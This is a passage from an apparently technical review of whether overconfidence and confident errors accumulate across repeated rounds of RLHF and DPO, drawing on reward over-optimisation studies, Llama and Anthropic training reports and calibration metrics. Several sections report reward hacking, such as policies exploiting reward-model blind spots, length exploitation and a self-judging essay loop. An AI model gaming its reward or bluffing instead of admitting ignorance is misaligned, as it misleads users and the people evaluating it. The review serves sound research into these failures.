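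The experiments tested for over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward from the small reward model while its score from the gold model stalls or falls. It was severe in the first round, when the average gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL). Answers were at most 256 tokens long, so at that divergence the policy made its tokens, on average, at least twice as probable as the SFT model did. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score at the same divergence.

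Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but some of its advantage may be due to quantity, since the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from only 1,000. Reward models that learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons also improved substantially, though that setting had four seeds instead of eight. This suggests that judging the policy's current answers helped in itself. Averaging the new reward model with older ones did about as well as using the new one alone, at least for the smaller reward models.

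Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Some of the error did not show in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the small and gold models, they found that in every round the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from SFT.

This is good evidence that fresh feedback can correct a reward model's mistakes, but the experiment defines a mistake as disagreement with the gold model. If the gold model gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone, as every reward model that Leng and colleagues or Fein and colleagues tested did, the small models would learn to do the same. A policy that sounded more confident each round would then appear to be improving. A bias shared by human raters would go undetected in the same way. Wolf and colleagues did not measure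 calibration, so their results can't show whether this happened in their experiment.

### Damage that later rounds did not undo

Restarting from SFT was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Matching runs that combined the preference data in the same way but restarted from SFT improved every round. The reward models were therefore becoming good enough to train a better policy, but the continued policy could not benefit from them.

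Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that after so much training the policy's answers varied too little for it to find better ones. Wang and colleagues describe the same obstacle for models that rarely state low confidence.

When training started from a blend of older and newer weights, performance improved steadily on average, more so with the larger reward model. However, the seeds that had over-optimised most did not recover.

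These runs don't test the earlier prediction about fixed and moving references, because the KL penalty was only 0.0001. With a penalty that small, a confidence premium of 0.05 would shift the log-odds by 500 in a single round if training reached its optimum. The length of training must therefore have limited how far the policy moved, rather than the penalty. Continued policies started each round further from SFT, but mainly because they kept their weights.

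Theory doesn't guarantee that such a loop converges, either. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, collecting new comparisons and refitting would produce the same reward model. Repeated rounds converge steadily to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly, but PPO generally violates the second condition.

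### When retraining reinforces the mistake

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic about the same loop. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they argue that ordinary training exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining the reward model on the resulting answers can strengthen the errors. They call this alignment collapse.

Their explanation is that the policy affects its own future reward, since its answers become the reward model's next training data. Ordinary RLHF ignores this effect and treats the reward model as fixed. A policy trained with the effect in view would avoid answers that the reward model currently overrates, because the next refit will mark them down. For a reward model fitted by squared error, a simplified version of the corrected reward is

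$$r(x,y)-\gamma\,\bigl(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\bigr)\,\lVert\nabla r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value, the squared gradient measures how easily retraining could change its score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reward model gives a confident fabrication 3 points and a hedged answer 2.5, and their true values are 1 and 2.5. Ordinary training favours the fabrication. If $\gamma$ times the squared gradient is 0.5 for both, the corrected scores are 2 and 2.5, and the hedged answer wins.

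Developers don't know $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. An answer loses extra points if its score fell at the latest retraining. This helps only with errors that the raters have started to notice. If raters score the fabrication as highly as the reward model does, its score won't fall and the estimated correction will be zero.

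The first experiment tested the idea on an artificial problem with a known right answer. The policy and a small neural network acting as the reward model took turns learning for 4,000 iterations. The ordinary policy moved towards the right answer and then drifted away from it, while the corrected one converged. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

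Their language-model experiment ran for 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a frozen Llama model supplied the preferences. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the best score, so an iteration was much smaller than a round in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. An AI judge then compared the final models on the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The corrected policy beat the ordinary one 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version that had to estimate the correction won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The correction helped, but these comparisons don't show whether the ordinary policy got worse from one iteration to the next.

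The conflict with Wolf and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the last part of their reward model to save computing power. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model each round and got the best results by keeping all the old comparisons. Both teams found that larger reward models made the loop safer. A reward model too limited to tell a well-founded claim from a bluff might therefore not learn the difference, however many new comparisons it is trained on.

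### Quality gains and growing habits

Experiments with repeated DPO usually report a win rate, which is how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) tested four methods over three rounds, with different prompts in each round. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
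|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| XPO (DPO with an added SFT term) | 33.4% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 42.4% |
| SimPO (a relative of DPO) | 33.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| POWER-DL (the paper's own method) | 33.4% | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% |

DPO made about three-quarters of its total gain in the first round and almost none in the third. POWER-DL, which the researchers designed to resist reward hacking, gained another 3.1 points in its third round, so levelling off isn't inevitable. It is hard to infer anything about confidence from these curves, because a judge that favors assertive answers would count some of the growth in confidence as quality, and a policy could keep getting more confident after its win rate stopped rising.

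*AIPO* (2024) better separates the effect of repetition from that of the amount of training. The researchers kept the total number of preference pairs constant and varied the number of rounds they were divided into. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better peak performance and more stable training. The researchers suggest this is because each round updates both the model that writes the answers and the reference model. Repetition itself therefore seems to have helped in this case.

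But iterative training also amplified length exploitation, where a model writes longer answers because the feedback rewards length. This result comes closest to demonstrating that a surface habit builds up under repeated preference training, and a confident tone is also a surface habit that feedback tends to reward. However, the length problem grew with the number of training steps, so a single long round might have produced it too. The parallel with confidence is also imperfect because answers can always get longer, whereas stated confidence can't exceed 100%. Not every pipeline has the length problem. In *Sail into the Headwind*, DPO gained 9.0 points on the length-adjusted score over three rounds and 8.4 on the unadjusted one, so longer answers don't explain its gains.

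### Answers that grow more alike

One measure of a model's confidence is how often its repeated attempts at a question agree. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tracked something close to this. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about common sense, mathematics and programming. Each model began with SFT on the training set. In every later iteration, it wrote 50 answers to each question, which the researchers marked right or wrong using an answer key. They then trained the model by SFT on the right answers, by DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or by alternating the two.

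Accuracy generally rose for four or five iterations and then levelled off or slipped. These are the peak accuracies for Mistral-7B, the model they studied most closely:

| Task | After initial SFT | Repeated SFT | Repeated DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
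| MBPP (programming) | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Over the same iterations, the sampled answers grew more alike under all three methods, and this was true of wrong answers as well as right ones. Wu and colleagues measured this by the number of distinct phrases, similarity of meaning and, in mathematics, the share of distinct equations.

They also looked at the problems that later versions solved and the initial SFT version had failed. When the initial version got up to 64 tries at each, it solved nearly all of them. The extra training seems mostly to have made the model pick better among answers it could already produce. (On CommonsenseQA this is weak evidence, because someone guessing among five options would almost certainly hit the right one in 64 tries.)

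Convergence on right answers is harmless or even good for calibration, but convergence on wrong ones is a concern because asking the model again would expose fewer errors. The measures don't show how often the model repeated the same wrong result, since two wrong solutions can use similar phrases and still end in different numbers. ECE could even have fallen if accuracy rose faster than agreement.

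Because an answer key determined which answers were correct, no rater could reward a confident tone. The answers converged anyway, so a model can become less varied without biased raters. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used a similar design with the same prompts every round and added a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer. This term could affect confidence, since DPO alone can widen the margin between two answers without making the preferred one more probable.

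Even a reward that carries no information can narrow a model's answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated self-distillation, where a model trains on its own samples. Sampling noise leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, but expected entropy falls. For example, a calibrated model might split its answers evenly between two towns. If chance moves the split to 60/40 in either direction, the model becomes more certain. It is still right half the time, but its most likely answer now has 60% confidence.

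The researchers checked this by reversing the reward, so that every sampled answer got −1. The theorem predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though common answers receive the most penalties, which should spread the probability out. Their experiment showed such drops. Preference training with large batches would average out much of this noise, and a KL penalty would counteract the rest, so the effect may be small in a real pipeline. Still, because of this effect, a rise in confidence over rounds of an experiment would not by itself prove that raters reward confidence.

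*No Model Required* (2026) reviews older work on this kind of narrowing. It credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing in 2024 that models repeatedly trained on generated text lose the rare parts of the distribution. It also cites evidence that diversity falls in proportion to the share of synthetic data, and Guo and colleagues' finding that variety in sentence structure declines fastest. None of this work involves preferences, but it suggests that old human-written data could slow the narrowing in an RLHF pipeline.

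Using several models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of models for ten iterations on their collective output, dividing a fixed amount of data among them. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the test text. A single model did best only at the start, when learning from the original data, and its perplexity then rose quickly. Four models gave the lowest average perplexity over the ten iterations, and over twenty iterations the best number of models was higher. In RLHF, raters choose among answers, but those answers usually all come from one policy.

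### Models that label their own answers

In self-rewarding methods, the model repeatedly writes several answers, judges them and trains on its own judgements. *CREAM* (2024) reports that the model labels pairs of answers with more certainty than is justified, and that the unreliable labels accumulate over the iterations. The paper finds that this problem is worst in small models, such as those with 7 billion parameters.

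Such labels are harmful in DPO because the optimal margin is infinite for any pair whose labels all favor the same answer. Overconfidence about which answer is better can therefore make the model overconfident in the answer itself.

*CREAM* proposes comparing the judgments of models from different iterations and relying less on a pair when those judgments differ. This should filter out random errors, but it would do little about a consistent preference for confident wording, because models that all share that bias would agree with each other.

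Some details of these methods could make accumulation more likely. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) replaces the reference with the latest model after every iteration, which is the setting where a constant premium adds up. It also makes the comparisons harder by raising the target score of the rejected answer from 3 in the first iteration to 5 and then 9. Once the two answers are close in substance, differences in tone might account for more of what the model learns, though nobody seems to have tested this.

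A related method trains the reward model, not the policy, on its own labels. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 answers to each prompt, used an existing reward model to pick the best and worst, and added these pairs to the training data. They prove that if the existing model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the chance that such a pair has the right label approaches at least $1-2\epsilon$ (90% for $\epsilon = 0.05$) as the number of samples grows.

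The method raised accuracy at predicting human preferences by up to about 2.3%, while earlier work reported a gain of about 1% from doubling the training data. But a label is "right" in the theorem if it matches what people prefer, including any preference for answers that sound confident. Training on the best and worst of 64 answers might even strengthen that preference, since the answer with the highest score from a biased model is likely to sound more confident than the one with the lowest. Pace and colleagues also kept only the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were most confident, which removes doubtful labels but leaves consistent biases in place. Their experiments cover one round of relabelling, so they don't show what a second would add.

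### Repetition without training

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Liangjie Huang and colleagues (not the team behind *The Alignment Paradox*), measured ECE from round to round. They gave Llama-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Each model answered, then went through several rounds of writing feedback on its own answer and revising it. ECE tended to rise with the number of revisions, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first.

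These rounds changed the prompt but not the weights. Each new answer depended on the earlier answers and feedback in the conversation, so anything the model had "learned" would disappear in a new conversation. The result shows that errors can build up in a context window, which is a different process from errors building up in weights or preference data.

The ECE values are also oddly high. Llama-2's highest, with plain prompting, was no more than 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.7 only if its accuracy is 30% or less, and guessing gets 25% on four-option questions. Long conversations may have interfered with the answers themselves. In one setting, the researchers attribute a late drop in Llama-2's accuracy to its limited context window.

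They also fine-tuned both models, using SFT on another team's examples of self-correction rather than training on preferences. Compared with plain prompting, this improved Llama-2's accuracy and lowered its ECE. In the DeepSeek model it worsened calibration, and with plain prompting it gave the lowest accuracy of any method. The researchers suspect that the data did not suit a model already trained for reasoning. This was the only part of the study that changed any weights, so the study does not show a consistent effect of training.

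The paper's abstract is inconsistent with its results on when to recalibrate. The method was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a learned number before converting them to probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its top choice. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round worked best. In the results, recalibrating once at the end gave a markedly lower ECE, and for Llama-2, recalibrating every round left ECE substantially higher than not recalibrating at all. The paper's conclusion matches the results. If the same held for training, developers could correct the probabilities once before release, but the model's wording would stay as confident as before.

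ECE can rise in such experiments even when confidence falls. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and then replied "Are you sure?" up to ten times. After the first challenge, accuracy fell from about 70% to 45% and ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.30. They report that the model was overconfident throughout, so its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) fell from about 87% to 75%, a smaller drop than the one in accuracy.

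Nearly all the harm came from the first challenge, after which accuracy stayed near 45%. The wording "Are you sure?" was responsible. GPT-3.5 began every reply to it with an apology and often abandoned a correct answer. When Krishna and colleagues simply repeated the original question, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over the ten iterations, without a comparable jump in ECE. Asking the model to gather relevant facts first had a similar effect.

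When a model judges its own revisions, its scores can also drift away from human opinion. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, with a second copy of the model as judge. The judge's scores climbed and stayed high, but human annotators' scores stalled and fell at the last revision. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation scored much as the humans did. When the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller and no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human scores rose in the later revisions.

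## What released models and their training reports show

Anthropic and Meta have both described training their assistants over several rounds, collecting new human preferences for each. Anthropic's policies and Meta's Llama 2 models started each round from an early model rather than the last version, so earlier rounds influenced later ones mostly through the answers and judgements collected along the way. Both companies tracked what people preferred from version to version, but neither appears to have published the policy's calibration after each round.

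### Anthropic's weekly updates

The earliest detailed account is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks. It mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, fitted new reward models to the mixture and trained new policies against those reward models.

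Each policy started from a model that had learned to behave as if a set of exemplary conversations preceded every chat, so the weights of earlier policies didn't carry over. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

The researchers worried about the data because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves raters with less to choose between. To counter this, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training, so that a rater could see an older policy's answer beside a newer one's.

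Adding comparisons of newer policies' answers produced a better policy, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. An experiment compared two policies trained with identical settings and equal amounts of preference data. The first policy's data came entirely from the starting model, while the second's also included answers from later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

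The answers crowdworkers prefer aren't always true. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often chose responses containing web links that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. It picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) to a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google.

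This example probably overstates the problem. Anthropic's staff wrote the misleading answer by hand, whereas the reward model had been trained only on model-written text. The honest answer was also useless, so confidence wasn't the only reason the reward model preferred the misleading one. RLHF also significantly improved the policy's score on TruthfulQA.

The reward model was also less reliable on better answers. The final version predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the starting model, but 67% for answers from the RLHF policies. If this pattern is general, each new round's corrections get noisier as the policy improves.

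### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. Meta collected preferences in weekly batches, totaling more than a million comparisons, and gathered new ones on the latest version before each round of tuning. It trained the helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, old and new.

Metaused rejection sampling until the fourth version, and after that it added PPO on top. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the next version learns to imitate it. According to a remark about sampling settings, every new version started from the base model.

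Restarting the weights did not stop problems from passing between rounds. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, so a skill that was scarce in those answers had little chance of reaching the third version, which turned out worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data solved the problem, but it gives no figures.

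Hedging could disappear in the same way, although nobody seems to have checked whether it did. The rhyming example does show that data from earlier rounds can prevent this kind of loss.

The sampling temperatures in the Llama 2 report come close to a measure of confidence over rounds. When Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers from an RLHF version and kept the best, the most effective temperature was 1.2 to 1.3, and Meta had to readjust it as training went on. As in temperature scaling, a temperature of 1.25 turns a 95/5 split between two tokens into about 91/9. A need for extra randomness is consistent with RLHF having concentrated the probabilities. However, Meta chose the temperature to find the highest-scoring answers, not to make confidence match accuracy, so it can't be converted into a calibration error.

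Meta reported checking the calibration of its reward models by having three annotators grade answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores matched their grades well. Meta also compared the scores with those of a second reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence, which it thought might be due to the repeated updates. Neither check would reveal a bias toward unfounded certainty that the annotators and both reward models shared.

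Meta started the reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge, reasoning that a mismatch could favour hallucinations. For example, a reward model can't distinguish an obscure painter's real birthplace from an invented one if its training data never mentioned the painter. Sharing a checkpoint helps with facts the chat model has learned, but where the chat model is confidently wrong, the reward model may start with the same error. The reward model could then pass errors from an old policy to a new one, even though the new policy doesn't start from the old one's weights.

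### What Meta corrected by hand

Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. The supervised data came largely from models. For each prompt, the best checkpoint from the previous round usually generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected one.

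In the early rounds Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in this data, and it wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. In later rounds it used hidden instructions to steer the tone of the sampled answers. So developers do notice stylistic habits and correct them between rounds, but unwarranted certainty is harder to notice than an excess of emojis because the reader has to know the right answer.

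Meta also found that training its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter one, on data the model had generated itself didn't help and could even make it worse. For programming, Meta solved this by running and testing the generated code, which provided an external check on whether it was correct.

Factual questions have no such test, so Meta built a substitute. It took a passage from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a question about it, and sampled several answers without showing the passage. Llama 3 then graded those answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently specific but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta trained the model to give the refusal instead.

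This procedure directly targets confident confabulation. It can catch a fabricated claim that the model repeats every time, which a check for agreement between samples would wrongly count as knowledge. It only covers facts in the chosen passages, and a judge from the same model family might miss some errors, although access to the passage should help.

It also makes any trend in Llama 3's calibration hard to interpret. Suppose ECE had stayed at 0.10 through all six rounds. Preference training might have had no effect, or it might have added 0.03 each round while the refusals took 0.03 away. A developer who left out the refusals would see ECE stay flat in the first case and rise in the second.

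### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable and that the way the field grades models then discourages admitting ignorance. This explanation does not require miscalibration to carry over from one round of RLHF to the next. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The bound assumes the base model is calibrated, in a weaker sense than having a low ECE. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it would no longer match the text it learned from. A well-calibrated base model can therefore still make these errors, which leaves open why later training doesn't replace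 the doubtful answers with admissions of doubt.

Kalai and colleagues blame binary grading. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" however small $p$ is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

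Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A leaderboard would rank the second higher, although it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the test's instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

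$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 75%, each error costs three points. (The paper gives two, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The honest model still scores 60, and the guesser drops to −20.

Binary grading puts the same pressure on every generation of models to answer rather than abstain, so it could keep confident errors common without any compounding. If it were the only cause, a model that already answered every question could not abstain any less, and its errors should decline as its knowledge grew. Compounding would increase confident errors from round to round even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

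Kalai and colleagues focus on why models answer at all and mostly leave aside how much they hedge, so their argument explains less well why models sound so sure. A test that checks only for the right date can give "probably 7 March" the same mark as "7 March". In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement between the answers suggests that the model was uncertain and guessing. Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in Mistral-7B, which usually repeated its confident errors when sampled again.

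The two explanations can also work together. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes hallucination both to binary grading and to reward models that favour confident, detailed answers over accurate ones. Benchmarks can also influence training because developers use them to make choices. Meta adjusted Llama 3's data in each round to improve performance on a wide range of benchmarks, and it usually drew new samples from the best checkpoint of the previous round. If tests that give no credit for abstaining help decide which checkpoint is best, the version that guesses more may be used to generate the next round's training data, which would pass the guessing on to later models.

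### GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol

A small experiment suggests that the newer of two OpenAI models is better calibrated than the older one, which would not be expected if confident errors always accumulated over generations. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. The models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

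The table shows results when the models received no information about where the texts came from. The last column pools several versions of the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +0.60 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.65 | +0.02 |
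| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +0.38 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −0.27 | +0.12 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy almost disappeared from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, about two years later. Accuracy rose by 38 points and stated confidence fell by 22, so better answers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the narrowing. GPT-4o never declined to answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, often on the grounds that nobody could reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. In 12 of those sessions, the prompt described the texts as part of a community-college exam.

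Lee thinks OpenAI may have deliberately trained for calibration and abstention, which is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence about training. DeepSeek V4 is much newer than GPT-4o but was just as overconfident and never abstained, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Claude Fable 5 was also miscalibrated, but it was underconfident.

GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because its confidence had essentially no relation to whether an individual answer was right. An average gap can also be small because overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others, errors that ECE would count.

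The size of the change also depends on the prompt, so part of what looks like a trait of the model is a response to the form of the question. When Lee described the texts as "a written survey", GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 46%. If it stayed about as confident as it was overall (85%), the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have shrunk to about 0.39 without any training. GPT-4o claimed 86% confidence when it had to pick one of the three writers, but when Lee asked for a probability for each, it spread its answers about as widely as a 60/25/15 split, on average.

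These are also only three texts on one subject, and judging a writer's age is different from recalling a fact. The result rules out the idea that every new generation must be more overconfident on every task, but we can't tell from it whether individual rounds of GPT-5.6 Sol's training improved or worsened calibration.

### Too many changes at once

Even a large set of hallucination scores for successive releases would have this problem, because developers change many things at once. A larger or better base model can answer more questions correctly, so it gives fewer false answers even if its handling of uncertainty hasn't changed. Search also reduces false answers by supplying facts the model lacks, but Kalai and colleagues point out that binary tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

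Longer reasoning can have a large effect on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the one D. Kalai and colleagues suspect the two models had similar training data. A chart of error rates would show a big improvement from V3 to R1, but not whether either model had become better at recognising what it didn't know.

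Developers also change the reward and the raters. Meta switched from rejection sampling alone to a combination with PPO partway through the Llama 2 versions. Anthropic thought its crowdworkers probably improved during the project. Its main weekly-update model also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings than the model it was compared with, so the researchers ran the separate experiment with equal data and identical settings. Outsiders comparing two public releases can't control for these differences.

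Finally, successive model releases don't correspond to successive rounds of RLHF. Meta trained five RLHF versions for Llama 2 and ran six rounds for Llama 3, on a newly pre-trained model. Comparing the two finished models would give only one measurement at the end of each sequence, which wouldn't show whether calibration had been rising or falling during the earlier rounds.

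## Measures that can be compared from round to round

A developer who kept the model from every round could measure each one, but a single ECE figure per round would not show how confidence and accuracy had changed. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer. If a round of training lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60%, ECE doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, although its confidence has not changed. If confidence and accuracy both rise by ten points instead, ECE stays at 0.10.

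The simplest fix is to report average confidence, accuracy, and the signed confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. Calculating the gap doesn't require grouping answers by confidence, and with 2,000 questions and 70% accuracy its standard error is only about one percentage point. It can't replace ECE, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

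### How ECE depends on the sample

In small samples, ECE overstates the true calibration error. If a group of 20 answers has a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will miss that figure by about 7 points on average, and misses in either direction add to ECE. A perfectly calibrated model tested on ten such groups would show an ECE of about 0.07, close to what OpenAI reported for GPT-4 after post-training. With 500 answers in each group, the spurious error would be about 0.014.

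*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias using simulated image classifiers whose true calibration error was known. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. If the first model in a series is the best calibrated, ECE will overstate its error the most, and later deterioration will look smaller than it is. Roelofs and colleagues also warn that the spread of confidence scores changes during training, and that this can affect a calibration measure more than any change in how confidence relates to accuracy.

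Grouping predictions can also hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) reports an image classifier whose calibration error was about 0.02 when measured with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

Two changes help with both problems. The first is to give every group the same number of answers, which reduced the bias of every grouped measure that Roelofs and colleagues tested. Groups of equal width work badly when most scores are close to 100%, since nearly all the answers then fall into the top group. The second is to subtract the error that chance alone would produce. For a group of $n$ answers with average confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the corrected squared error is

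$$(c-a)^2-\frac{a(1-a)}{n-1}$$

If a model claims 85% confidence on 20 answers and gets 16 right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0025. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance, 0.0084, as a correction gives −0.0059. The negative result means the gap is smaller than chance would usually produce. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often.

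For models that are clearly miscalibrated, Roelofs and colleagues got better results with another method, which keeps adding equal-sized groups as long as accuracy rises from each group to the next. The method assumes that more confident answers are right more often. They justify this for models trained to maximise likelihood, but RLHF trains for something else. Lee found that confidence and correctness were negatively correlated in several chat models, so the subtraction method seems safer here.

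A third option is to do without groups. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, start from the problem that tiny changes in confidence can change ECE drastically. Suppose a model's confidence is exactly 50% on every question and it is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence shifts to 50.1% on the right answers and 49.9% on the wrong ones, ECE without grouping jumps to about 0.5, because accuracy is now 100% at one confidence value and 0% at the other. With grouping, ECE jumps only if a group boundary happens to fall at 50%.

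SmoothECE averages the errors over an automatically set range of neighbouring confidence values, so a small change in the model produces a small change in the score. A score of 0.05 means adjusting the confidence values by 0.05 on average would be enough to calibrate the model perfectly. The accompanying software also gives confidence intervals, which makes the measure convenient for comparing rounds. But like the corrected ECE, it doesn't show whether confidence has risen or accuracy has fallen.

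### Inflated confidence and lost discrimination

Training could raise confidence in every answer by a similar amount, or it could weaken the relationship between confidence and being right. Measuring both requires something more than the signed gap. One candidate is AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Another is the Brier score, the squared error in RLCR's reward, here averaged over all answers. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

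$$\text{Brier}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(c_m-a_m)^2-\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(a_m-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

Here $n_m$, $c_m$ and $a_m$ are the size, confidence and accuracy of group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar a$ is overall accuracy. The first part, reliability, is a squared version of ECE. The second, resolution, is large when accuracy differs greatly between groups. The last, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

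Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, assigning 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and its accuracy in each half exactly matches the assigned confidence. The table shows how four kinds of change would affect the measures.

| Change | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Resolution | AUROC | Wrong among answers at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
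| None | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Confidence rises throughout | 94% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 30% |
| Both halves become 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Model always claims 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.50 | No such answers |
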